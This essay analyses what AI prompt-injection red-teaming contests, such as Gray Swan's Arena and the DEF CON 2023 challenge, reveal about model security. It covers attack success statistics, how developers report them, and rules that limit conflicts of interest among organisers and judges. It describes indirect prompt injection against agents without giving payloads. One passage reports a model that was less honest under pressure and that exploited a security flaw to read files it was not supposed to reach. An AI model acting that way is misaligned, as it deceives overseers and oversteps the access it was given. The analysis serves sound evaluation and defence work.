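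## What a contest result says about a developer's safety

After a contest, a developer can claim that it took part, or that its model did better than others, resisted a certain amount of attack, or is safe. The contest alone doesn't fully establish any of these claims.

| Claim | What else must be true | Whether a contest can show it |
|---|---|---|
| We took part | The developer chose to expose the model and let the organiser publish the score | Only if the organiser says who agreed to what |
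| Our model did better than others | Attackers tried equally hard on every model, under similar settings, and the rivals' models are current | Mostly, until the next models come out |
| Our model resisted this much attack | The attackers' number, skill and knowledge are known, and customers get the model that they attacked | Yes for those attackers, but not for better ones |
| Our model is safe | The contest covered every serious kind of harm, and the remaining failures are rare enough to accept | No |

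A model's presence in a contest is weak evidence of its quality. Nine developers had models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and the highest attack success rate among those models was 17 times the lowest. Some of the nine may not have chosen to take part, since Gray Swan didn't need permission to test models with public weights.

### Doing better than other models

Contests are most useful for comparing models. CAISI argues that the sharp differences in the Arena's results can help customers judge the risks of models they might use. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, and chance is unlikely to explain it. Participants succeeded in 61 of 11,969 attempts on it, or 0.51%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.40% to 0.65%. Even if the 61 successes were variants of about 15 ideas, which would double the margin of error, the interval would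 stay below the 1.0% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model.

All 13 models were vulnerable, including the best, Claude Opus 4.5, which participants broke in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Its failure rate was 0.5% of attempts but 35% of scenarios, so Anthropic could truthfully report the first figure and a critic the second.

Organisers can also choose which figure to emphasise. A summary of a talk by Gray Swan's Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports an attack success rate of 100% in the company's earlier tests of agents, because every agent failed at some point. It also reports one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Gray Swan sells protection against these attacks, so it has as much reason to emphasise the 100% as a developer has to emphasise the lowest figure available.

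### How much attack a model resisted

Attackers can try more than once, so even a 0.51% success rate can give them a high chance of succeeding eventually. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts, 1 − (1 − 0.0051)ⁿ, would be about 40% for 100 attempts, 50% for 136 and over 99% for 1,000.

The attempts weren't independent, though, partly because some scenarios were much harder than others. If participants had spread their attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, and the 24 in which nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 were truly unbreakable, the success rate in the other 13 would be about 1.5%. Someone who made 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario would then have about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once, because most scenarios would be impossible to break.

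Gray Swan's other tests show the same pattern. On a benchmark of attacks from the UK AISI challenge, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63.0%, according to a chart described in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025).

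Another kind of dependence helps the attacker. When Gray Swan reran attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again, according to Dziemian and colleagues. Someone who obtains a working attack therefore has roughly an even chance on the next try, instead of one in 200. The number of successes also rose steadily until the end of the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

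Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on "single-turn" vulnerability because participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack, such as knowing exactly which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. A criminal who sends a poisoned email often doesn't know which agent will read it or what tools the agent has. Some models also lacked the filters that would protect a real product. But the rates don't cover an attacker who adjusts the attack over several exchanges.

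Even for a single turn, "upper bound" is a bit too strong. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, later did far better than the human participants against GPT-5.1. The scoring also generally excluded harmful actions that the agent revealed to the user, even though telling the user about a deleted file doesn't restore it. Dziemian and colleagues warn that the absolute rates don't measure a model's security in real use.

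Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is a serious risk because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Most emails and web pages contain no attack, however, so the risk depends on how many do:

expected successes per day = inputs per day × share containing an attack × attack success rate

Suppose an agent reads 5,000 inputs a day and one in 1,000 contains an attack as good as those in the Arena. If 0.51% of these attacks succeed, one would succeed about every 39 days. If only one input in 100,000 contained such an attack, one would succeed about every 11 years. A contest measures only the success rate. A company that wants to call its agent safe also needs to know how many inputs the agent reads and what share of them contain such attacks.

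### When nobody succeeds

A developer might treat a test with no successful attacks as proof that its model can't be broken. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how high the true rate could still be. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So:

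upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ number of attempts

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, never succeeded in scenarios where the model operated a computer and used extended thinking (more reasoning before it acts). Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic later said the test had 14 scenarios, which fits the percentages in the system card. That makes 2,800 attempts, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the success rate per attempt.

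But 200 attempts at one scenario are not independent tests. Counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 14, or about 21% (19% by the exact formula), so the result is compatible with Shade breaking nearly one in five new scenarios. The result also depended on extended thinking. Without it, Shade broke the same model in 4 of the 14 scenarios (28.6%). Anthropic didn't call the model unbreakable and said it would develop stronger attacks.

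The same rule applies to the 24 Arena scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 never failed. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each scenario would have had about 323, and the true failure rate in any one of them could still be as high as 0.9%, which is higher than the model's overall rate.

### From the contest to the launch post

The public sees Gray Swan's results mainly through developers' system cards and launch posts. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic gave attack success rates for each kind of agent. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3.

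When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, it wrote that the model was "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model in the industry". The claim was broader than the evidence in the accompanying chart, which included only two models from other companies, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The Arena later supported the claim against models from eight other companies. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it shared the findings "not to claim the problem is solved" and that determined attackers would probably do better.

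Willison pointed out that the chart could be read less favourably, since one attack in 20 worked and ten attempts gave an attacker a one-in-three chance of success. He concluded that people should design software on the assumption that a motivated attacker will get through. The full headline of The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* added that the model still fell to strong attacks "alarmingly often". The attacks were unusually strong because Gray Swan had picked ones that worked on several models, which partly explains why the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt is about nine times the model's rate in the Arena.

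In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the executive summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the best result yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. In the same paragraph, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to two earlier Claude models in resisting attacks on agents. It scored between them on the coding and computer-use tests. Quoting only the benchmark record would make the model sound like a bigger advance than Anthropic thought it was.

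By July, Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark from the UK AISI challenge, because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark, with attacks from a later round of the Arena, and calls Opus 5 "the most robust model evaluated". An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Switching benchmarks was reasonable, because the old one could no longer show whether a new model was better.

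Gray Swan tested Claude without additional safeguards, but rivals' public models may have had some, so the comparison may have understated Claude's lead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a target in the contest that produced the attacks, so its score wasn't directly comparable. Anthropic and other developers had helped to build the benchmark, although Gray Swan is a separate company and Anthropic reported the results under the heading "External Red Teaming".

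Some coverage separated the figures from their caveats. Schneier on Security quoted the rates but began the quotation just after Anthropic's explanation of the different safeguards. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on a separate test with a success rate of zero. The article explains that the zero applied only with Auto Mode, an extra layer of protection in some Anthropic products, but someone who read only the headline would credit the model.

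Less than six weeks later, the same models had much worse scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives Opus 5 a rate of 4.8% within 15 attempts, up from 2.0%. The older Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The most likely reason is that Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37 and added more than 600 attacks. Both sets of scores can be accurate, because a score depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

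Fable 5.1 itself had a rate of 1.0%, the best so far. That result is partly due to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a safety filter passed it 23% of the test runs, including about half of those on coding. Anthropic says this didn't weaken the defence, since attackers succeeded once in 1,653 runs on the older model and four times in 5,471 runs on Fable 5.1. But with only one success, the older model's true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Customers get the same arrangement, so the score is a better measure of the product than of the model.

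Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in recent contests, explaining that such models usually do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored attacks to them. This makes the comparison between the remaining models fairer, but it also means that every published score measures resistance to attacks that people wrote for other models. A real attacker targeting Fable 5.1 would write attacks for that model. Earlier system cards reported on a live bounty in which people attacked Anthropic's newest model directly, but the one for Opus 5 wasn't ready when that model came out.

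The September system card also shows that a prompt injection score is weak evidence of safety in general. The new model had the best score yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It reported that the new model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that during an outside test it had used a security flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

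### Whether taking part is a sign of safety

Taking part arguably gives the public some information even without a good score, because a developer that knew its model was weak might prefer to stay away. A developer that lets hundreds of people attack its model risks a bad result, and organisers have published bad results under companies' names, as Gray Swan did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta employees even co-authored the paper that reports SecAlign-70B's poor score.

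Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something that others can't observe directly. A signal works only if it is a greater burden for those who lack the quality in question. Paying for prizes doesn't signal safety, since $50,000 costs a careless developer the same as a careful one. A published score does, because a weak model is more likely to embarrass its developer.

Suppose that taking part earns a developer publicity worth 4 points and a published bad score loses it 10. A developer whose strong model has a 20% chance of a bad score can expect to gain 2 points (4 − 0.2 × 10), while one whose weak model has an 80% chance can expect to lose 4. Only the first will take part, so the public can infer from a developer's decision whether its model is strong. If developers can keep bad scores anonymous, both will gain 4 points and take part, and the public can no longer tell them apart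 by that decision.

The UK AISI challenge, with its seven anonymous models, was closer to the second case, though it isn't public whether their developers could see the scores before asking for anonymity. If readers assumed that hidden scores were bad, developers with good scores would have a reason to reveal them. That assumption would sometimes be unfair, because a developer may want anonymity for a model it hasn't announced yet. Gray Swan named all 13 models in the Arena, so taking part there is a better signal. It isn't clear from either contest's published account whether a sponsor could have withdrawn its model after seeing early results.

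Entering a contest is further weakened as evidence that a model is already strong by the data that developers receive. A list of successful attacks is most useful to a developer whose model has many flaws, so the developers who risk the worst results may also gain the most from entering. That is good for safety because it draws weak models into testing.

Developers have more control over their own system cards than over a contest's results. Anthropic has still published some very bad figures, such as Shade's 87.5% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in coding scenarios. That figure did Anthropic little harm, because it appeared next to a much better one for the new Claude Opus 4.5. Bad figures for a model being launched are more convincing, because a developer that cared only about publicity would leave them out. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 with published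 rates from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the kind of agent and the conditions.

### The 2023 event at DEF CON

The first large public contest of this kind let developers benefit from taking part at almost no individual risk. In August 2023, the AI Village, a group of hackers and researchers, held the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON with White House backing. It was the largest AI red-teaming exercise at the time, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Eight companies lent models, which about 2,200 people attacked in 50-minute sessions, choosing from 21 challenges on subjects such as misinformation, bias and security. The organisers hid the models' names from participants.

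In a 2024 report based on more than 17,000 conversations, the organisers described what participants had tried and what had worked, but didn't rank the companies. Each developer could therefore say it had opened its model to public attack at an event the White House supported. Outsiders couldn't tell whether its model had done better than the others or how many attacks it had resisted.

A few months before that report, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined the event in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, alongside five exercises by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. They warned that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk of AI comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They thought red teaming could be valuable, but objected to how vaguely companies and policymakers used the term. President Biden's executive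 order on AI, for example, mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying which flaws it should find or what should happen afterwards.

Some of their criticisms apply to the DEF CON event. Crowds with little time tend to go for whatever is easy to break, so harder problems may go untested. Participants could reach the models only through an online interface, while experts hired by a developer sometimes get a version without safeguards. There was also no standard for what to publish, and the public saw specific examples of harmful output from only three of the six exercises.

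When the organisers announced the event in May 2023, the AI Village's founder, Sven Cattell, argued that companies' own red teams worked mostly in private and that the models' problems would persist until many more people knew how to test them. The organisers wanted to train more testers, and for that purpose 50 minutes each for 2,200 people is better than months for a dozen specialists. This is a good answer to the complaint that the participants weren't experts, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to use the event as evidence about its model, because training the public is different from measuring a model.

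Microsoft's red team acknowledges in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that there is "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current AI red teaming works. The team describes red teaming as an attempt to imitate real attacks on a complete system, instead of testing only the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* similarly argues that most exercises focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and adds that red teaming is only a small part of what AI security needs.

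Later contests fixed some of the problems from 2023. Feffer and colleagues had listed questions that any exercise should answer, and the Arena's organisers answered most of them. They named the models, described what the attacker could see and control, published the rules for success and stated who would receive the data. Participants had weeks instead of 50 minutes. Gray Swan could also rerun the attacks on newer models, so a developer's word was no longer the only evidence that its models had improved.

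Two of the questions remain largely unanswered. One is what level of risk would be acceptable. Nobody set such a level for the Arena before it began, so no score could count as a pass or a failure. The other is who has to fix the flaws and who checks that they did. The AI Village tried one approach at DEF CON in 2024, when 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants earned money by showing that the model's documentation needed to change. This gave their findings a definite consequence, but the developer judged those findings itself, through a panel from OLMo's own safety programme.

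## Rules that limit the conflicts

An organiser can limit a conflict of interest by removing the interest or by taking decisions away from the person who has it. Disclosure, the most common remedy, only makes the conflict known and leaves other people to decide what to do about it.

### Disclosure

In a contest, disclosure means publishing who paid, who advised on the criteria and which companies the judges work for. It costs almost nothing, and outsiders need it to check whether the organiser has followed any other rule. But in some experiments, disclosure made biased advice worse.

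*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Some participants guessed the value of a jar of coins after seeing it briefly from a distance, with advice from others who had examined it closely. Cain's dissertation gives the results for 147 students. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested $16.48. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested $20.16 if the guesser didn't know about this conflict, and $24.16 if the guesser did.

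Guessers earned $1.25 a round when they knew about the conflict and $1.59 when they didn't. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). Guessers who knew don't seem to have discounted the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect guessers to discount what they say, or because they feel that a warning makes exaggeration fair. A judge who works for a developer might similarly feel freer to reject a doubtful attack on its model once everyone knows who employs her.

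Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found much the same with advice on house prices. Sunita Sah repeated that study in 2019, and her advisers also gave more biased advice when they disclosed the conflict. Like the original study, hers found that disclosure had little or no effect on how people responded to the advice.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when people can punish bad advisers or learn from feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but his point about how easily bias can be detected is useful for contests. Disclosure should work fairly well when a program scores the attacks and outsiders can rerun them, but less well when a judge decides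 how severe a flaw is.

The timing of disclosure also matters. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a payment scheme that gave them a conflict. 63% accepted the scheme when their choice would stay secret, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. The advice was also less biased on average with disclosure. An organiser should therefore tell potential judges, while they can still decline the role, that it will publish their interests.

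A developer's adviser can also put pressure on an organiser by disclosing an interest. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found that people may trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more obliged to follow it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which 52% of people followed bad advice when the adviser's interest was secret, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. Refusing after a disclosure would have seemed like an accusation. The effect was weaker when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. An organiser could therefore publish the adviser's interests itself and make decisions without the adviser in the room.

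All these experiments involved small payments and people with no professional reputation at stake, so the effects on contest judges could be quite different.

### Recusal, divestment and separate roles

Recusal means that a judge steps aside from a decision in which they have an interest. Stepping aside only from rulings on their employer's model stops judges from protecting it, but isn't enough in a contest that ranks models. Suppose OpenAI and four rivals each supply one judge who follows this rule. The four rivals' employees then rule on every attack on OpenAI's model, and they have an interest in accepting it. To avoid this, developers' employees would have to stay out of all rulings. The organiser would lose the judges who know the models best, though it could still send them technical questions and publish the answers.

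An expert can stay involved by selling their shares, as Dan Hendrycks said he would do with his stake in Gray Swan. This removes the financial interest in the shares but not a salary, a board seat or the hope of a job. Someone who judges a contest for a few weeks also has little reason to sell shares that might soon be worth much more, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Organisers will usually find it easier to appoint a judge who owns none. An organiser whose customers are developers cannot remove its own conflict so easily, because it would have to give up their business.

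Organisers can also stop any company from holding two roles that conflict. The most important separation is between the owner of a target and the people who write the criteria or judge the attacks. Banning target owners from sponsoring would achieve less, because a sponsor with no say over the rules has few ways to change a score. Separation requires more people and contracts, and it doesn't stop informal influence, since whoever writes the criteria will usually know who is paying for the prizes.

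### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A sponsor that dislikes a contest's results can fund another organiser instead. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had even more power over the auditors who measured their pollution, because each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, less than it cost to take the measurements properly.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to submit these audits. About half of them, which the researchers chose at random, had new rules for two years:

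- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

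The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports this as a 28% reduction. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The average depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

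Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these figures tentative. They also warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide, with plants paying a fixed price for their audits.

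An AI contest has only a handful of developers and few organisers able to run it, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants, most of them textile factories, and dozens of audit firms. A model's attack success rate is also harder to back-check than pollution, which is a physical quantity, because the rate depends on who attacks the model and how. Finally, a developer can refuse to take part in a contest, while Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off.

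Random assignment is the hardest part to copy. If five organisers each tested one model, a lenient organiser would make the model it tested look safer than the others. A ranking needs one organiser to test all the models, so random assignment is more useful for deciding which judge reviews which attack. Fixed fees and back-checks would be easier to adopt.

The small number of developers also makes it hard to test whether new rules work. Suppose an organiser applied new rules to two of five developers, chosen at random, and kept the old rules for the other three. There are ten possible pairs, so even if the new rules had no effect, the chosen two would have the two largest changes in score one time in ten. That result would therefore be weak evidence that the rules work.

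The closest equivalent to Gujarat's central fund would be a pool that sponsors pay into without choosing the organiser, the subject or the judges. No sponsor could then reward a particular organiser for a good score. Sponsors could still stop contributing after a bad score, though multi-year commitments would delay this. Some would also give less, since many companies sponsor a contest because they care about its subject or want its data.

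### Scenarios, data, publication and appeals

If people without ties to the developers write the scenarios and keep them secret, no developer can train on them beforehand or steer them towards its model's strengths. This leaves fewer people to choose from, since *The Grey Hoodie Project* found that many AI professors had received money from large technology companies. Banning all of them would be excessive, and banning only those recently funded by developers in the contest would exclude fewer people. Outsiders may also write less realistic scenarios, because developers see far more real attacks on their products.

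The scenarios are also hard to keep secret once the contest begins. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer could read the scenarios as soon as participants start attacking. If the contest lasted several weeks, the developer could then adjust the model or its filters.

Sharing the attack data equally would remove one advantage of sponsorship. Every developer that met the same security conditions would receive the same attacks at the same time, whether or not it had paid. Large companies could still make better use of them than small ones. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, and developers won't want rivals to have a list of ways to break their products. Delaying the release while developers fix the flaws would help with both problems.

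Before it knows the results, an organiser can also commit to publishing them and announce which models it will test, how it will calculate the scores and when it will release them. If a developer then obtained anonymity after a bad score, or persuaded the organiser to drop an awkward scenario, the change would be obvious. The developer could still quote the results selectively in its own announcements, and some developers might refuse to take part on these terms. The commitment needn't create a security risk, because the organiser can publish scores without publishing working attacks.

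Finally, appeals to an outside body prevent a judge with a stake in the result from making the final decision. UK AISI heard appeals in the agent challenge, though it depends on developers for access to their models. Appeals take experts' time and can delay the prizes. They also correct only individual rulings, so they do little about a biased choice of scenarios.

### What only developers can provide

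The main objection to strict rules is that they could make a contest fair but leave the organiser without models to test. How serious this is depends on which of the developers' contributions others could provide.

Money is the easiest developer contribution to replace. Even the $300,000 in prizes for Indirect Prompt Injection Black is a small sum for a government or a large foundation. An organiser with such funding can also buy model access instead of accepting credits from developers.

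Outsiders can supply some of the expertise that developers bring to a contest. For example, academics designed AgentDojo, and DARPA's organisers wrote most of the software flaws for their final by hand. But outsiders know less about how a particular model works and which attacks its developer has already seen. An organiser can get some of this knowledge by asking developers for written comments, without giving them a vote.

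Only developers can give access to their closed models and fix the flaws that researchers find, although a general safe harbour for researchers would reduce the need to ask permission each time. An organiser can get money from other sources, so it has little reason to give developers influence in return for funding, but it may have to compromise to get access.

How far a contest should compromise depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find flaws, developers can reasonably suggest scenarios, because they know where to look and no models are being ranked. If the aim is to compare models, it may be better to go without a model than to let its developer help write the test. Customers can still use a fair ranking of four models, while a fifth model's score would be hard to interpret if its developer had influenced the scenarios.

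Developers have accepted some strict terms, such as DARPA's control of the scoring in the AI Cyber Challenge. But the UK AISI challenge would have lost nearly a third of its models if the developers of the anonymous ones had refused to take part under their own names.

### A contest with five developers' models

Suppose a public agency runs a four-week contest to compare how well five developers' current models resist indirect prompt injection. The contest tests the models as customers get them, including any filters. The figures in this example are invented, except those about real contests.

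The agency has $750,000. It spends $300,000 on prizes, $250,000 on a company to run the platform, $100,000 on scenarios and $40,000 on checks. The remaining $60,000 pays for 300,000 attempts at 20 cents each. The budget is less than 3% of the prize money in the AI Cyber Challenge, so a government could afford it without sponsors.

| Task | Who does it | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for the contest | The agency | The government may want its own country's companies to do well |
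| Choosing the criteria | The agency, after publishing developers' comments | The agency may avoid criteria that would make developers refuse |
| Writing scenarios | Researchers with no money from the five developers in the past three years | The researchers may want to work for a developer later |
| Running the platform | A company that the agency chooses and pays a fixed fee | The company may sell other services to developers |
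| Supplying the models | The developers, at their normal prices | The developers can see the attacks and could change their models |
| Judging | A program, with appeals to a university panel | The university may receive money from a developer |
| Receiving the attacks | All five developers, and outsiders who pass the same security checks | Companies with more staff and computing power benefit most |
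| Publishing the scores | The agency, on a date it has already announced | The agency wants the developers to return next year |

Before the contest, the agency publishes its scoring formula and its grounds for excluding attempts. Developers can withdraw only before the first attack, and the agency lists any that refused to take part. Developers' employees can't enter or judge. This goes further than the US prize statute, which doesn't mention the owners of targets.

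The researchers write 45 scenarios. The agency publishes 10 for practice, uses 30 in the contest and keeps 5 secret for its own checks. Each developer agrees to leave its model and filters unchanged for the four weeks, but the agency needs a way to verify this.

The agency can do so with a version of Gujarat's back-checks. After getting the developers' consent to unannounced tests, it opens ordinary customer accounts under names they don't know. It pays testers to write 400 new attacks for the secret scenarios and tries them on each model through these accounts, then through the contest's own connection. It uses the ordinary accounts first so that the developers can't prepare for the attacks.

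Suppose 40 of the 400 attacks succeed through the ordinary accounts and 20 through the contest connection. If the attacks are independent, the gap of 5 percentage points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The agency would have good reason to ask whether the developer had given the contest a safer version. If the counts were 28 and 20, the gap would be only about 1.2 standard errors, so a developer could make the contest version slightly safer without the agency noticing.

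A program checks whether each attack caused the harmful action. The agency publishes one set of scores for all successful attacks and another for those that the agent also concealed from the user, because choosing only one set might favour one model. It uses a language model from a company outside the contest to judge concealment. Participants and developers can appeal to the university panel, whose members don't see the models' names.

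The panel also reviews some rulings that nobody appealed. A random sample wouldn't be enough for the most resistant models. If the panel found no mistakes in 500 rejected attacks, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, which is higher than Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate in the Arena. The panel should therefore concentrate on near misses, such as cases where the agent began the harmful action but the program didn't record it as complete.

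After the contest, each developer immediately gets the attacks on its own model so it can fix the flaws. After 60 days, the agency publishes the scores under the models' names, whether or not the developers have finished their fixes. After 90 days, all five developers and the approved outsiders receive the attacks on every model, except for a random fifth that the agency keeps for future tests.

The agency's dependence on developers for access to their models is the hardest conflict to remove. A developer that comes last can refuse to return, and the agency may soften next year's rules to persuade it. An agreement covering three contests would help if developers were willing to sign it before seeing any scores. A government that buys AI models could also make taking part a condition of its contracts. The agency and the developers that wanted those contracts would then need each other equally.
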